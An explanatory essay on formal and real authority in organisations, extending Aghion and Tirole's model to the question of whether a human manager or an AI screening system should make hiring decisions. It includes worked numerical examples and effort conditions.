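# Formal and Real Authority in Dividing Decisions Between Humans and AI

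## The right to decide and control over the decision

Formal authority is the right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the outcome. Economists separate the two because different people in an organisation routinely hold them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give the example of the modern corporation, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever projects the divisions send up. At each level, someone has the right to refuse but seldom knows enough to use it. Aghion and Tirole modelled this mathematically, and Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, later adapted the model to an organisation that can give the final decision to either a person or an AI.

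Aghion and Tirole credit two predecessors for the idea behind their model. One of them, the economist Herbert Simon, defined the right to decide as a kind of permission in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). A worker accepts a boss's authority when he lets the boss choose what he does on the job, within a range he is willing to accept. An employment contract gives the employer this latitude, whereas a sales contract specifies beforehand what the seller will deliver. Simon's definition does not require the boss to know what she is choosing.

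In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (English translation 1947), the sociologist Max Weber observed that officials own none of the equipment or premises they work with but still acquire great power over administration. For example, a trained permanent official tends in the long run to get his way against his "nominal superior", a Cabinet minister who is not a specialist. Weber called bureaucratic administration "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge", and Aghion and Tirole built their model on the same idea. In it, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too sharply.

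### One vacancy, an owner, a manager and an AI

Suppose a firm has one vacancy, and its owner wants to hire the applicant who will earn the firm the most. She employs a hiring manager to look into the applicants, and the firm also has an AI that screens applications. The manager has preferences of his own. He may prefer a candidate who needs little training or, as Athey and colleagues suggest, he may want to discriminate by race or gender. He may also notice things about an applicant that aren't in any CV. In the models, the owner is the principal, who allocates the right to decide and whose payoff the arrangement should serve. The manager is the agent, who investigates the options on her behalf.

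Suppose the owner keeps the right to decide, so nobody joins the firm without her signature. The manager has spent a week on references and interviews, while she has spent no time on them and the AI has found nothing useful. He proposes an applicant. She can refuse, but she cannot tell who would be better and knows that some of the other applicants would be disastrous, so she signs. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without the information needed to judge it. The owner has formal authority, but the manager has real authority. If the AI had identified the applicant who suits her best, she would have overruled the manager and hired that applicant, and she would have held both kinds of authority.

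A manager who has the right to decide can likewise lose some control over the decision to an AI. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, who generally believed that they had the final say in hiring. Yet generative AI was helping to define the qualifications for the job, draft the interview criteria and summarise what candidates had said, so it shaped the material on which the recruiters based their judgement. The study relies on the recollections of a small group of volunteers, and it did not test whether they would have hired different people without the AI. Still, many of the recruiters thought they were deciding, unlike Aghion and Tirole's owner, who signs because she knows that she is uninformed.

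*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes a related, more general argument that a system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers retain formal sign-off. This can happen even if a manager understands the options he sees, provided he doesn't know about the ones left out.

People with the right to overrule do use it, and not always because they know better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a screening test for job applicants but left managers free to hire against its recommendations. The results suggested that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they knew something the test had missed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, an uninformed superior never overrules. Aghion and Tirole also warn that counting how often superiors overrule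 people understates the superiors' control, since subordinates stop proposing what they expect to be rejected. The study avoids this problem because a test's recommendations don't change in anticipation of being overruled.

### What each side stands to gain

The models assume that the vacancy has at least three applicants, who all look alike before anyone investigates. One is best for the owner and one is best for the manager. At least one would be so bad that an owner or manager who knows nothing about the applicants would rather leave the post empty than pick at random.

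The owner gains B from hiring her favourite candidate, and the manager gains b from hiring his. B is profit, while b is a private benefit that need not be money, such as an easier working life or better career prospects. If the firm hires the manager's favourite, the owner receives αB, and if it hires hers, the manager receives βb. The shares α and β lie between 0 and 1 and are called the congruence of the two parties. When α is 1, the owner loses nothing if the firm hires the manager's favourite instead of hers. When α is close to 0, his favourite is worth almost nothing to her, though still no less than an empty post.

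The table gives the payoffs in symbols. K_P and K_H are the losses from a bad hire to the principal and the human agent. The example numbers use B = 100, b = 10, α = 0.6 and β = 0.5.

| Whom the firm hires | Owner's payoff | Manager's payoff | Example (owner, manager) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's favourite | B | βb | 100, 5 |
| The manager's favourite | αB | b | 60, 10 |
| An unsuitable applicant | −K_P | −K_H | −300, −30 |
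| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

With one applicant of each kind, the owner would lose about 47 on average from a random pick and the manager would lose 5, so neither would gamble. A manager who has learned nothing therefore prefers to admit it, and the owner can infer that a manager who proposes someone has looked into the applicants. If she approves his candidate, she expects to gain 60. If she rejects his candidate and picks blindly between the other two, she expects to lose 100. Her best choice is to rubber-stamp his proposal, even though she knows he has proposed his favourite and not hers.

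Aghion and Tirole also describe a simpler case in which only two applicants are worth considering. One yields B to the owner and the other yields nothing. One, not necessarily the same one, yields b to the manager and the other yields nothing. Then α and β are equal, and both are the probability that the owner and manager favour the same person. Congruence can thus mean a reliable partial agreement or a chance of complete agreement. The two are equivalent for someone who cares only about the average payoff, as the owner does in the model.

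The manager learns what every applicant is worth with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. He chooses e, which measures his initiative, and bears a cost g(e) that rises at an increasing rate. The marginal cost is close to zero at first and grows without limit as e approaches 1, so a manager with anything to gain always investigates a little but never until he is certain. The owner learns the payoffs with probability E. In the 1997 model she has to investigate for herself, at a cost in time and effort. In Athey and colleagues' model, the AI learns the payoffs for her with probability E at no further cost, and the manager is assumed to know how reliable it is.

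Events follow the same order in both models. The owner first allocates the right to decide, and the investigations follow. Whoever lacks the right then reports as much of their findings as they choose, and the holder of the right picks an applicant or leaves the post empty.

Suppose the manager is informed with probability e = 0.5 and the owner with probability E = 0.4. If the owner keeps the right to decide, she has real authority with probability 0.4, when she is informed and hires her favourite whatever the manager has found. The manager has real authority with probability (1 − E)e = 0.3, when only he is informed and he gets his way. In the remaining 0.3 of cases neither is informed and the post stays empty. If the manager has the right to decide instead, he hires his own favourite whenever he is informed, with probability 0.5. When he is not, he accepts any suggestion the owner can make,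 because 5 is better than nothing. The two arrangements differ only when both are informed, which happens with probability eE = 0.2. In all other cases the outcome depends only on who is informed. This comparison holds e and E fixed, but in the models the manager's effort depends on how likely he is to be overruled.

### Why the contract names a decider

The owner would do better with a contract that obliged the manager to find and hire the applicant who is best for her, but she cannot write one. When they agree on terms, neither knows who will apply or what any applicant will be worth, and Aghion and Tirole assume that the parties cannot describe the options in advance in a form they could put into a contract. The contract they can write is what economists call incomplete. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), written for the award to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains Hart's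 central idea: a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do in future must specify who has the right to decide when they disagree. Ownership is one way of assigning that right, since the owner of a machine may decide how to use it. A contract, a company's charter or the law can also assign it directly.

The basic model rules out solving the problem with pay, such as a bonus for every recruit who turns out to be profitable. It assumes either that the manager dislikes income risk so much that only a fixed wage will do, or that no contract can refer to the owner's benefit. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption later in their paper. Their reliance on incomplete contracts matters less than it may appear, because in an earlier version they let the parties describe the options in advance and found that, under weak assumptions, the best contract was still an allocation of authority,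 possibly a random one, as long as the manager did not respond to money.

### What an informed party can prove

The manager can prove some of what he learns. If he finds that an applicant holds a rare licence, he can show the owner the certificate and she can check it at once. Aghion and Tirole call this kind of information hard. It is verifiable, meaning that the other party can confirm it without effort or expense. His impression that an applicant will get on well with the team is soft, or unverifiable. He can report it only as a suggestion, which the owner can follow or ignore. Athey and colleagues assume that both the manager and the AI make verifiable reports.

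In the basic model, an uninformed owner approves the manager's proposal whether or not the information is verifiable. If it is verifiable, she learns what the proposed applicant is worth to her, but not whether she would have preferred someone else. If it is unverifiable, she learns neither, but she approves because the manager's favourite is worth αB to her on average, which is more than zero.

Verifiability matters when the manager might want a candidate who would harm the owner. Aghion and Tirole sketch an example in which one of the serious options brings the principal a loss. If information is verifiable, the owner can refuse to sign until the manager proves that his candidate is not the harmful one. She still cannot pick her own favourite, so most of the real authority stays with him, but her formal authority protects her against the worst result, which it could not do if she had to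 take his word.

### Giving the right away and promising not to use it

Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" to mean that the agent receives the right to decide and the principal cannot take it back. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy argue that this is impossible inside a firm, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision and so formal authority stays at the top. In their view, delegation within a firm is a promise not to interfere, which lasts only as long as the boss finds it worth keeping. To transfer the right itself, the firm would have to transfer ownership, for instance by selling the unit that makes the decision.

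In the hiring case, the owner has promised the manager that the choice is his. He proposes his favourite, worth 60 to her, but the AI has identified an applicant worth 100. Breaking the promise gains her (1 − α)B = 40 today. If she will never deal with this manager or any other again, she breaks it, and a manager who foresees this does not believe her. If she has many more posts to fill, breaking it also brings a future loss, because her managers stop believing her and put less work into their searches. The promise is credible only if that loss exceeds the immediate gain. Closer congruence makes the promise easier to keep because it reduces that gain, which is only 10 at α = 0.9.

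Aghion and Tirole also recognise such promises and distinguish them from rubber-stamping. An owner who rubber-stamps the manager's choice does not know of a better applicant, whereas an owner who keeps her promise may know of one and still let the choice stand. They suggest that a patient superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling proposals only when they would cause her a loss, and for leaving smaller disagreements alone.

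Baker, Gibbons and Murphy seem right about an ordinary instruction from an owner to a manager, which the owner can withdraw the next day. Their claim is weaker where a charter or a statute protects the right, as with the powers that company directors hold against shareholders. Many cases fall in between, because taking a decision back can be possible but expensive. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Suppose the manager may hire without the owner's approval, and dismissing his recruit and starting again would cost her 50. She will accept a recruit who is worth 40 less to her than her best applicant. She will step in for a senior post, where the same disagreement might cost her 200.

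## Why the prospect of being overruled reduces initiative

A hiring manager gains from his research only if it changes who gets the job. When the owner has the right to decide and already knows which applicant suits her best, she hires that person whatever he has found, so he gains nothing from his research. The more often he expects this, the less he investigates. Aghion and Tirole derive this result from a model in which the owner and the manager each choose how hard to investigate, so E and e depend on who has the right to decide.

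### What each side earns

After the contract gives one of them the right to decide, both investigate at the same time. Neither sees how hard the other is working, but each correctly anticipates it. Aghion and Tirole also consider an owner who waits for a proposal before investigating, and reach essentially the same results.

If the owner has the right to decide, she hires her own favourite with probability E and the manager's with probability (1 − E)e. If the manager has the right, he hires his own favourite with probability e and hers with probability (1 − e)E. There are four expected payoffs, one for each person in each case. Each is the sum of that person's payoffs from the two possible hires, weighted by these probabilities, minus their cost of investigation, which is g_P(E) for the owner and g(e) for the manager.

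| Who decides | Owner's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |
| Manager | eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |

With both efforts held fixed, formal authority is worth Ee(1 − α)B to the owner, which is her payoff when she has it minus her payoff when the manager does. Who has it matters only when both are informed, which happens with probability Ee, and in that case she loses (1 − α)B if the manager gets his way.

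In the hiring example, suppose B = 100, α = 0.6, E = 0.4 and e = 0.5. The owner expects 58 before costs if she keeps the right to decide and 50 if she gives it to the manager. The difference of 8 is Ee(1 − α)B, or 0.2 × 40. By the same subtraction, the manager gains Ee(1 − β)b from having the right, which is 1 when b = 10 and β = 0.5.

### How much each side investigates

Each party investigates up to the point where a slightly higher chance of being informed costs as much as it brings. Suppose the owner has the right to decide. When she is informed, the manager gets βb whether or not he has learned anything. When she is uninformed, he gets b if he has a candidate to propose and nothing if he hasn't. Becoming informed is therefore worth (1 − E)b to him, and he chooses e so that

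(1 − E)b = g′(e),

where g′(e) is the marginal cost of raising e. If he has the right to decide, he gets b for certain once he is informed. Without information he can only follow the owner's suggestion, if she has one, which is worth Eβb on average. The difference between the two determines his effort:

(1 − βE)b = g′(e).

The owner's conditions follow in the same way. When she decides, she can rubber-stamp his proposal if she knows nothing, which is worth eαB on average, so she investigates until

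(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E).

When he decides, her information is useless whenever he has his own, and the condition becomes

(1 − e)B = g_P′(E).

Giving the manager the right to decide therefore raises his reward for becoming informed by (1 − β)Eb, the chance that the owner is informed times what he would lose if she overruled him. The increase is zero if she never learns anything or if he is equally happy with her favourite. The owner's reward for becoming informed falls by (1 − α)eB. These two changes reinforce each other because each side investigates less when the other is likely to know more.

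Aghion and Tirole assume that each pair of conditions has a single, stable solution, meaning that if one party's effort changes slightly, the two parties' responses bring both efforts back to that solution. They then show that when the manager has the right to decide, he investigates more and the owner investigates less. She loses control both because she can no longer overrule him and because she is informed less often.

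### A worked example

Let B = b = 1, let an effort of x cost either side x², and let α and β be equal. (The general model requires a cost that rises without limit near certainty. This one does not, but a reward of at most 1 keeps both efforts at or below one half.) If the owner decides, the conditions are 1 − αe = 2E and 1 − E = 2e, which give E = (2 − α)/(4 − α) and e = 1/(4 − α). If the manager decides, the two efforts swap values.

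| α and β | Who decides | Owner's effort E | Manager's effort e | Owner's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Owner | 0.412 | 0.294 | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| 0.6 | Manager | 0.294 | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.346 |
| 0.9 | Owner | 0.355 | 0.323 | 0.416 | 0.423 |
| 0.9 | Manager | 0.323 | 0.355 | 0.423 | 0.416 |

The owner keeps the right to decide at 0.6 and gives it away at 0.9. At 0.6, giving it away would lower her payoff by 0.048 if efforts stayed the same, and the change in efforts would raise it by only 0.036. At 0.9, the change in efforts raises her payoff by less, about 0.019, but losing control lowers it by only 0.011 because she likes his favourite nearly as much as her own.

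At 0.9, she gains from delegating because her cost of investigating falls from 0.126 to 0.104, which outweighs the fall in her average profit from the hire, from 0.542 to 0.527. The firm fills the post exactly as often as before, with probability 0.563, because she and the manager have swapped effort levels. He has taken over some of her work, which is also why he would prefer her to keep the right to decide.

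In this example the owner delegates when congruence is above about 0.697, except at 1, where she is indifferent because the two never disagree. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2014) describes the same kind of cut-off in a version where effort costs x²/2. If B and b are again 1, these lower costs lead whoever holds the right to decide to investigate until certain, while the other does nothing. The owner then gets one half if she keeps the right and α if she delegates it, so the cut-off drops to 0.5. The cut-off thus depends heavily on the cost of investigating.

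### When better information makes the owner worse off

Suppose the owner holds the right to decide, and her cost of investigating doubles to 2E². At α = β = 0.6, her payoff falls from 0.346 to 0.315, but at α = β = 0.9 it rises from 0.416 to 0.428 because the manager works harder. Her chance of being informed falls from 0.355 to 0.155, so he expects her to overrule him less often and raises his effort from 0.323 to 0.423.

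An owner can gain in this way because, when she chooses her effort, she takes the manager's effort as given and ignores how hers affects it. She investigates until the cost of a little more equals what it brings her. Investigating slightly less would therefore barely reduce her payoff if the manager's effort stayed the same, but if he knew about it in advance, he would work harder and she would profit. At 0.9, with the original cost, her best commitment is E = 0.091, which would give her 0.455, more than she gets from delegating.

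He has no reason to believe her, because once he has responded with an effort of 0.455, she would rather investigate up to 0.295. Giving away the right to decide is a cruder commitment, but it is credible. An owner who has too much other work to look closely makes a similar commitment.

Aghion and Tirole credit earlier versions of the idea that too much information can hurt a principal to Michael Riordan, Klaus Schmidt and Jacques Crémer. Riordan's version concerns a firm that takes over a supplier. According to the summary in Riordan (2007), *Vertical Integration*, the takeover gives the firm better information about the supplier's business. But the supplier's managers, who are now employees, have less reason to invest in the business because the owner can take more of the return.

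Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, explains his version with a government that owns a firm and can therefore see its costs. The government chooses the best level of production for those costs and pays the subsidy required, so a manager on a fixed wage has no reason to lower them. If the government sells the firm to its manager, it can no longer see the costs. To stop him from exaggerating them to get a larger subsidy, it orders less production when he reports high costs. He makes a profit only when costs are low, so he works to lower them. The drawback is that a firm whose costs are in fact high produces too little.

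In *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995), the principal's information is about the agent's performance. If she can obtain it easily, she may find it harder to commit to threats, which weakens his incentives. All three arguments, like the 1997 model, depend on the principal being unable to promise convincingly that she won't do something she will want to do once informed. Aghion and Tirole added that information determines who has real authority, and that the right to decide affects who makes the effort to become informed.

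### Why checking for misconduct works differently

In many economic models, closer checking makes people behave better. A taxpayer who expects an audit is more honest, and a manager is less likely to embezzle from a firm that inspects its accounts. If an inspector catches a thief with probability E and the penalty is F, the expected penalty is EF, which rises with E. Aghion and Tirole call these monitoring models and point out that in all of them both parties know beforehand which action is wrong.

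In the hiring case, nobody knows beforehand which applicant would be the wrong choice. The owner can learn that the manager's candidate is second best for her only by finding out who is best, and then she no longer needs his advice, so her effort replaces his instead of measuring it. As E rises, his reward, (1 − E)b, falls, and the outcome becomes a poorer measure of his work because it depends on that work less often.

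Both kinds of checking can occur in the same job. If the owner phones the referees to confirm that the manager spoke to them, she is monitoring him, and he has more reason to make the calls, but he has less reason if she interviews the applicants herself. The 1997 result applies only to the second kind of checking, in which the supervisor may learn enough to decide without him.

### Conceding decisions to keep the manager

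An owner may also let a manager make some decisions to get him to take or keep the job. Aghion and Tirole mention how an employee dresses, wears his hair or lives outside work. Control over such matters has little effect on how hard he works but may matter a great deal to him. If the owner leaves them to him, she can pay him less or keep control of something else.

To see which decisions she should concede, hold the efforts fixed and suppose that the manager will leave unless his total benefit reaches some minimum. Let μ be what one more unit of benefit for him is worth to her, given that she must otherwise provide it in another way. Conceding a decision costs her Ee(1 − α)B and brings him Ee(1 − β)b. She should concede it if

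(1 − β)b / [(1 − α)B] > 1/μ.

The efforts drop out because the loss and the benefit both arise only when both sides are informed. For the vacancy, the ratio on the left is 5/40, or 0.125. Suppose the two also disagree about the manager's working hours. Her favourite schedule is worth 5 to her, his is worth 8 to him, and each gets a quarter of their own best payoff from the other's favourite. The ratio is then 6/3.75, or 1.6, so the case for letting him set his hours is much stronger than the case for letting him choose the recruit.

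This calculation is less reliable when efforts can change. If efforts are fixed, the right to decide can only benefit the manager, but in the worked example with congruence of 0.9 it leaves him worse off, because the burden of the extra work outweighs what he gains from getting his way. The calculation is safer to apply to personal matters such as dress, because they require hardly any investigation.

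If the manager comes to like the owner's choices better, so that β rises, both reasons to delegate weaken. He minds being overruled less, so there is less reason to compensate him with decisions. He would also put less effort into a decision of his own, since her suggestion is a better substitute for his research. The effect of a larger B is harder to judge, because the owner has more to lose from a choice she dislikes but also investigates more if she keeps the right to decide, which discourages the manager further.

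An owner who already knows the subject well has little to gain from a manager's initiative. If the manager has the right to decide and her own probability E of being informed exceeds α, she would prefer him to stay ignorant, because he would then take her suggestion, worth EB on average, instead of his own favourite, worth αB. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep central control of the activities they know best.

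Evidence from companies is broadly consistent with this. According to Aghion and colleagues, a study of French and British firms by Acemoglu and colleagues (2007) tested a closely related model, in which an owner can learn from other firms in the industry. Owners delegated more where they could learn less from other firms: in young firms, in firms unlike their competitors and in firms close to the technological frontier. Aghion and colleagues also report more decentralisation where trust, which they treat as a proxy for congruence, is higher. These patterns support the predictions about who should decide, but they do not show that having the right to decide led managers to investigate more, since an owner would also delegate to managers who already knew more.

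### What the manager tells the owner

The right to decide also affects what the manager is willing to share before the search begins. Suppose he knows from experience that only graduates of two training programmes are worth considering. If he tells the owner, her search takes less effort and E rises.

If the owner is informed, a manager without the right to decide gets βb. If she is not, he gets b when he is informed himself, or eb on average. A small increase in E therefore changes his payoff by (β − e)b per unit, so he shares the hint only if β is greater than e. In the worked example, he shares it at a congruence of 0.6, since his effort is only 0.294. If congruence is below about 0.268, the conflict between their aims leads him to withhold the hint, and this threshold is well inside the range where the same conflict leads the owner to keep the right.

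A manager who has the right to decide has no reason to fear an informed owner. He can ignore her suggestion if he already has a preferred option and use it if he doesn't, so her becoming informed is worth (1 − e)βb to him, which is never negative. In the basic model, he therefore communicates at least as much as a subordinate would.

Aghion and Tirole give two reasons why the order may reverse. If passing on the hint takes some trouble, a manager who is nearly certain to be informed anyway may not bother, while a subordinate who trusts the owner may still find it worthwhile. And if the manager cares about money, he might hide that he and the owner want the same applicant, so that he can demand a payment for choosing her favourite. Relatedly, Crémer (2009) concludes in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* that cutting the flow of information between a principal and an agent can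 strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what he knows.

### A manager who already has someone in mind

In a footnote to their 1997 paper, Aghion and Tirole give a case in which delegation makes the manager less diligent. In hiring terms, suppose the manager has an old friend who wants the job. The manager knows without any research that he would get a benefit b_A, greater than βb, from hiring the friend, and that the owner would suffer a loss.

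As long as the owner has the right to decide, she will not accept the friend, and the manager's reward for investigating is still (1 − E)b. If he has the right, he can always hire the friend. Research is worth only the improvement on that, so his effort satisfies

b − b_A = g′(e).

When b_A is greater than Eb, the manager investigates less with the right to decide than he would as a subordinate. In the worked example at 0.9, the owner would normally delegate. But if the friend is worth 0.95 to the manager and −0.2 to her, his effort is 0.025 with the right to decide and 0.323 without it. If she delegates, the owner stops investigating because he would never take her suggestion, and her payoff is −0.17. She would get 0.416 by keeping the right.

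Aghion and Tirole reply that no sensible contract would leave this option open. If both sides know about the friend when they sign, they can exclude him by name. If they learn only later that he would be harmful, the contract can let the owner veto him in that case and leave every other choice to the manager. Either way, the manager loses his safe alternative, so delegation again raises his effort.

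The reply is persuasive, because the counterexample works only if the friend is worse for the owner than an empty post. If he were slightly better than that, she too would hire him when neither side had found anyone. The manager could then fall back on his friend under both arrangements, and his reward for investigating would be (1 − E)(b − b_A) as a subordinate and b − b_A with the right to decide, so delegation would increase his effort. The counterexample therefore depends on a harm to the owner that also justifies a veto. A veto would fail if the manager could present his friend as the result of an honest search, but then the owner's right to refuse would protect her no better. The reply does narrow the result, which holds for delegation with suitable limits but not for every transfer of the right to decide.

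Later economists studied what those limits should be. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, shows that a principal may want to forbid a safe option even if she and the agent agree about every outcome. In his example, the right choice is low, middle or high, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Each side loses 4 if the choice is one step off and 16 if it is two steps off. An agent who knows nothing picks the middle and loses 3 on average, so learning the truth is worth at most 3 to him. If the principal forbids the middle, he loses 7 on average when ignorant and 1 when informed, so learning the truth is worth up to 6. When the research costs between 3 and 4, the ban lowers their combined losses, including the cost of research, even though it sometimes rules out the best choice.

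Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, extend the idea to an agent whose aims differ from the principal's, as the manager's do. Like Szalay, they assume that the contract can specify which decisions are allowed; the 1997 model rules this out. If the agent leans only slightly towards higher decisions than the principal wants, the principal's best list of allowed decisions leaves out the highest ones and those around the decision he would make without investigating. Depending on how much effort investigating takes, she may even prefer this agent to one who shares her aims. To make him investigate, she has to remove the decision he would favour without information, and she loses less by removing it because it isn't the one she would favour herself.

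## Giving the final decision to the AI or to the human

In Athey and colleagues' model, a free AI with reliability E investigates in place of the owner. The owner only chooses whether the AI or the manager has the right to decide.

In the basic comparison, the AI shares the owner's preferences, so if it is informed and has the right to decide, it hires her favourite applicant. Its reliability is the same whoever decides. This is an important difference from the 1997 model, where the owner investigates less once she has given the right away. Aghion and Tirole also took the owner's reliability as fixed when they advised her to keep control of what she knows best. Athey and colleagues derive a rule that also covers an AI that is often uninformed.

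### From the contract to the hire

The order of events is the same as in the 1997 model. The owner first allocates the right to decide, then the investigations take place, and finally whoever lacks the right reports to whoever holds it.

If the firm lets its software send out the job offer without anyone's approval, for example, the AI has the right to decide. If the AI has learned nothing, it rubber-stamps the manager's proposal, as an uninformed owner would, so the manager has real authority. If the manager has the right to decide but has learned nothing, he follows the AI's recommendation, if it has one.

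The owner has to allocate the right to make the final decision before anyone knows whether the AI will be informed. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, favour a more selective arrangement for fact-checking, in which the AI makes the decisions it is confident about and people make the rest.

### Payoffs and effort

The payoffs are the same as in the 1997 model, but without the owner's cost of investigation. Let e_AI be the manager's effort when the AI decides and e_H his effort when he decides himself.

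| Who decides | Owner's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI | EB + (1 − E)e_AI αB | Eβb + (1 − E)e_AI b − g(e_AI) |
| Manager | e_H αB + (1 − e_H)EB | e_H b + (1 − e_H)Eβb − g(e_H) |

The manager's effort conditions are also unchanged. If the AI decides, he investigates until

(1 − E)b = g′(e_AI),

and if he decides himself, until

(1 − βE)b = g′(e_H).

The right to decide raises the human's reward for becoming informed by (1 − β)Eb, so he again works harder when he has that right, unless β is 1 or the AI never learns anything.

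A more reliable AI reduces the human's effort under both arrangements. When the AI decides, he expects it to overrule him more often. When he decides, he has a better recommendation to fall back on. The second effect is weaker because he gets only a share β of b from the AI's choice. If β is 0.2, raising E by 0.1 lowers his reward for becoming informed by 0.1b when the AI decides but by only 0.02b when he does.

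The manager never loses by having the right to make the final decision, because the AI does not do less work when he has it. He could work exactly as hard as he would if the AI had the right, and still get his way when both are informed. In the 1997 model, having the right could make him worse off. In the earlier example with congruence of 0.9, he preferred the owner to keep the right because she would otherwise have left more of the work to him.

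The owner loses one of her reasons to delegate. In that same example, she gave the manager the right to decide largely because this reduced her own cost of investigating. Suppose an AI takes over her research and is informed as often as she was when she had the right to decide, with probability 0.355. She now gets 0.542 if the AI decides and 0.540 if the manager does, so she no longer delegates to him. If the AI costs her nothing, she benefits from letting the manager decide only because he becomes informed more often.

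### The rule for choosing who decides

Suppose the AI has the right to decide and the owner considers giving it to the manager. At his current effort, she would lose (1 − α)B whenever both were informed, because he would hire his favourite instead of hers. This happens with probability e_AI E. But he would also become informed more often, by e_H − e_AI. Each time that happened, the firm would hire his favourite, worth αB to her, instead of relying on the AI, which is worth EB on average. She should therefore give him the right if

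(e_H − e_AI)(α − E)B > e_AI E(1 − α)B.

The left side is the value of his additional research, and the right side is what the owner loses by giving up control. B appears on both sides and cancels, so the size of the owner's stake doesn't affect who should decide, provided that α, β, E and the manager's own stake stay the same. It mattered in the 1997 model because an owner with more at stake investigated more.

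Athey and colleagues write the rule as a condition for giving the right to the AI. Comparing the owner's two payoffs and subtracting EB from each side gives

(1 − E)e_AI α ≥ e_H(α − E).

If E is below α, dividing both sides by e_AI(α − E) leads to

(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ e_H/e_AI.

The right side is how many times as likely the manager is to be informed when he has the right to decide as when he doesn't. The left side is the ratio that would just make up for the owner's loss of control. With α = 0.9 and E = 0.5, it equals 1.125, so the owner gains from letting the manager decide only if doing so makes him over 12.5% more likely to become informed.

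If E is at least α, the owner should always let the AI decide. She then gets EB from the AI's own choices, and perhaps more from the manager's proposals when the AI knows nothing. If the manager had the right to decide, she could get no more than EB, however hard he researched, because his favourite is worth no more than that to her. In the original hiring example, where α is 0.6, an AI that is informed 60% of the time should therefore have the right to decide, even if the manager would research tirelessly if he had it instead.

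Below this cut-off, two limiting cases hold whatever the cost of effort. If α is 1, the owner likes the manager's favourite as much as her own. She loses nothing by letting him decide and gains from his additional research, so he should have the right to decide whenever β is below 1. If β is 1 and α is less than 1, the manager is perfectly happy with the AI's choice. Having the right to decide does not make him work harder, so the AI should decide.

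In this model, a highly reliable AI gets the right to decide because the owner has little use for the manager's research. *AI as Strategist*, which models influence as well as control, finds instead that an AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest.

### A worked example

Let effort cost e²/2, so that its marginal cost is e, and let B = b = 1. The manager's effort is then 1 − E if the AI decides and 1 − βE if the manager decides. Suppose α is 0.9, so the owner likes the manager's favourite nearly as much as her own, and E is 0.5, so the AI is informed half the time. The table compares a manager who would get little from the AI's choice with one who would get almost as much from it as from his own.

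| β | Who decides | Manager's effort | Firm hires owner's favourite | Firm hires manager's favourite | Post stays empty | Owner's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | AI | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 0.2 | Manager | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.860 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | AI | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | Manager | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.720 | 0.601 |

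At β = 0.2, the owner should let the manager decide. She gains 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 from his additional research and loses only 0.025 by giving up control. She hardly ever gets her favourite applicant, but the post stays empty in 5% of cases instead of 25%.

At β = 0.9, losing control still lowers her payoff by 0.025, but his effort rises by only 0.05, which raises her payoff by 0.02. She should therefore let the AI decide, although the difference is tiny. The two arrangements are equally good for her at β = 0.875.

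When the AI decides, her payoff is the same in both cases because β doesn't affect the manager's effort. He gets βb whenever the AI is informed, whether or not he has worked. If he has the right to decide, a higher β makes him more content to do no research and follow the AI, so the right motivates him only to the extent that he would dislike the AI's choice.

In *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Athey says that even if the AI can make the better decision, "you might still want to let humans be in charge" because it motivates them to pay attention. In a variation on the example, α is still 0.9, but E is 0.7 and β is 0.5. A manager with the right to decide is informed with probability 0.65, so the AI is informed more often than he is, and when informed it makes a better choice for the owner. The owner nevertheless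 gets 0.83 if the manager decides and 0.781 if the AI does. The AI fills most of the gaps in the manager's knowledge when he decides, but he does so little research when the AI decides that he fills few of the gaps in its knowledge.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites the 2020 model to support a similar conclusion, that an organisation may do best to let people decide even if the AI is better at statistical prediction. The model supports this only when the AI's reliability is below α. A manager whose favourite is worth 0.9 to the owner may keep the right to decide if the AI is informed 70% of the time, but not if it is informed 90% of the time.

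### Why the two kinds of congruence pull apart

The parameters α and β both measure how closely the two sides' interests agree, but they have opposite effects on who should decide. When α is high, the owner loses little from the manager's choices, which favours letting him decide. A high β favours the AI because the manager loses little from its choices, so the right to decide gives him little extra reason to work.

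The case for giving the manager the final decision is therefore strongest when the disagreement matters much more to him than to the owner. Suppose that two applicants would earn the firm nearly the same profit, but he would have to spend months training one of them. If the AI would choose the applicant who needs training, he has a strong reason to find the other, and the owner loses little if he succeeds. The case for giving the AI the final decision is strongest when the disagreement matters much more to the owner. For example, the manager may slightly prefer an applicant who lives near the office, but she would lose a great deal of profit if he hired that person.

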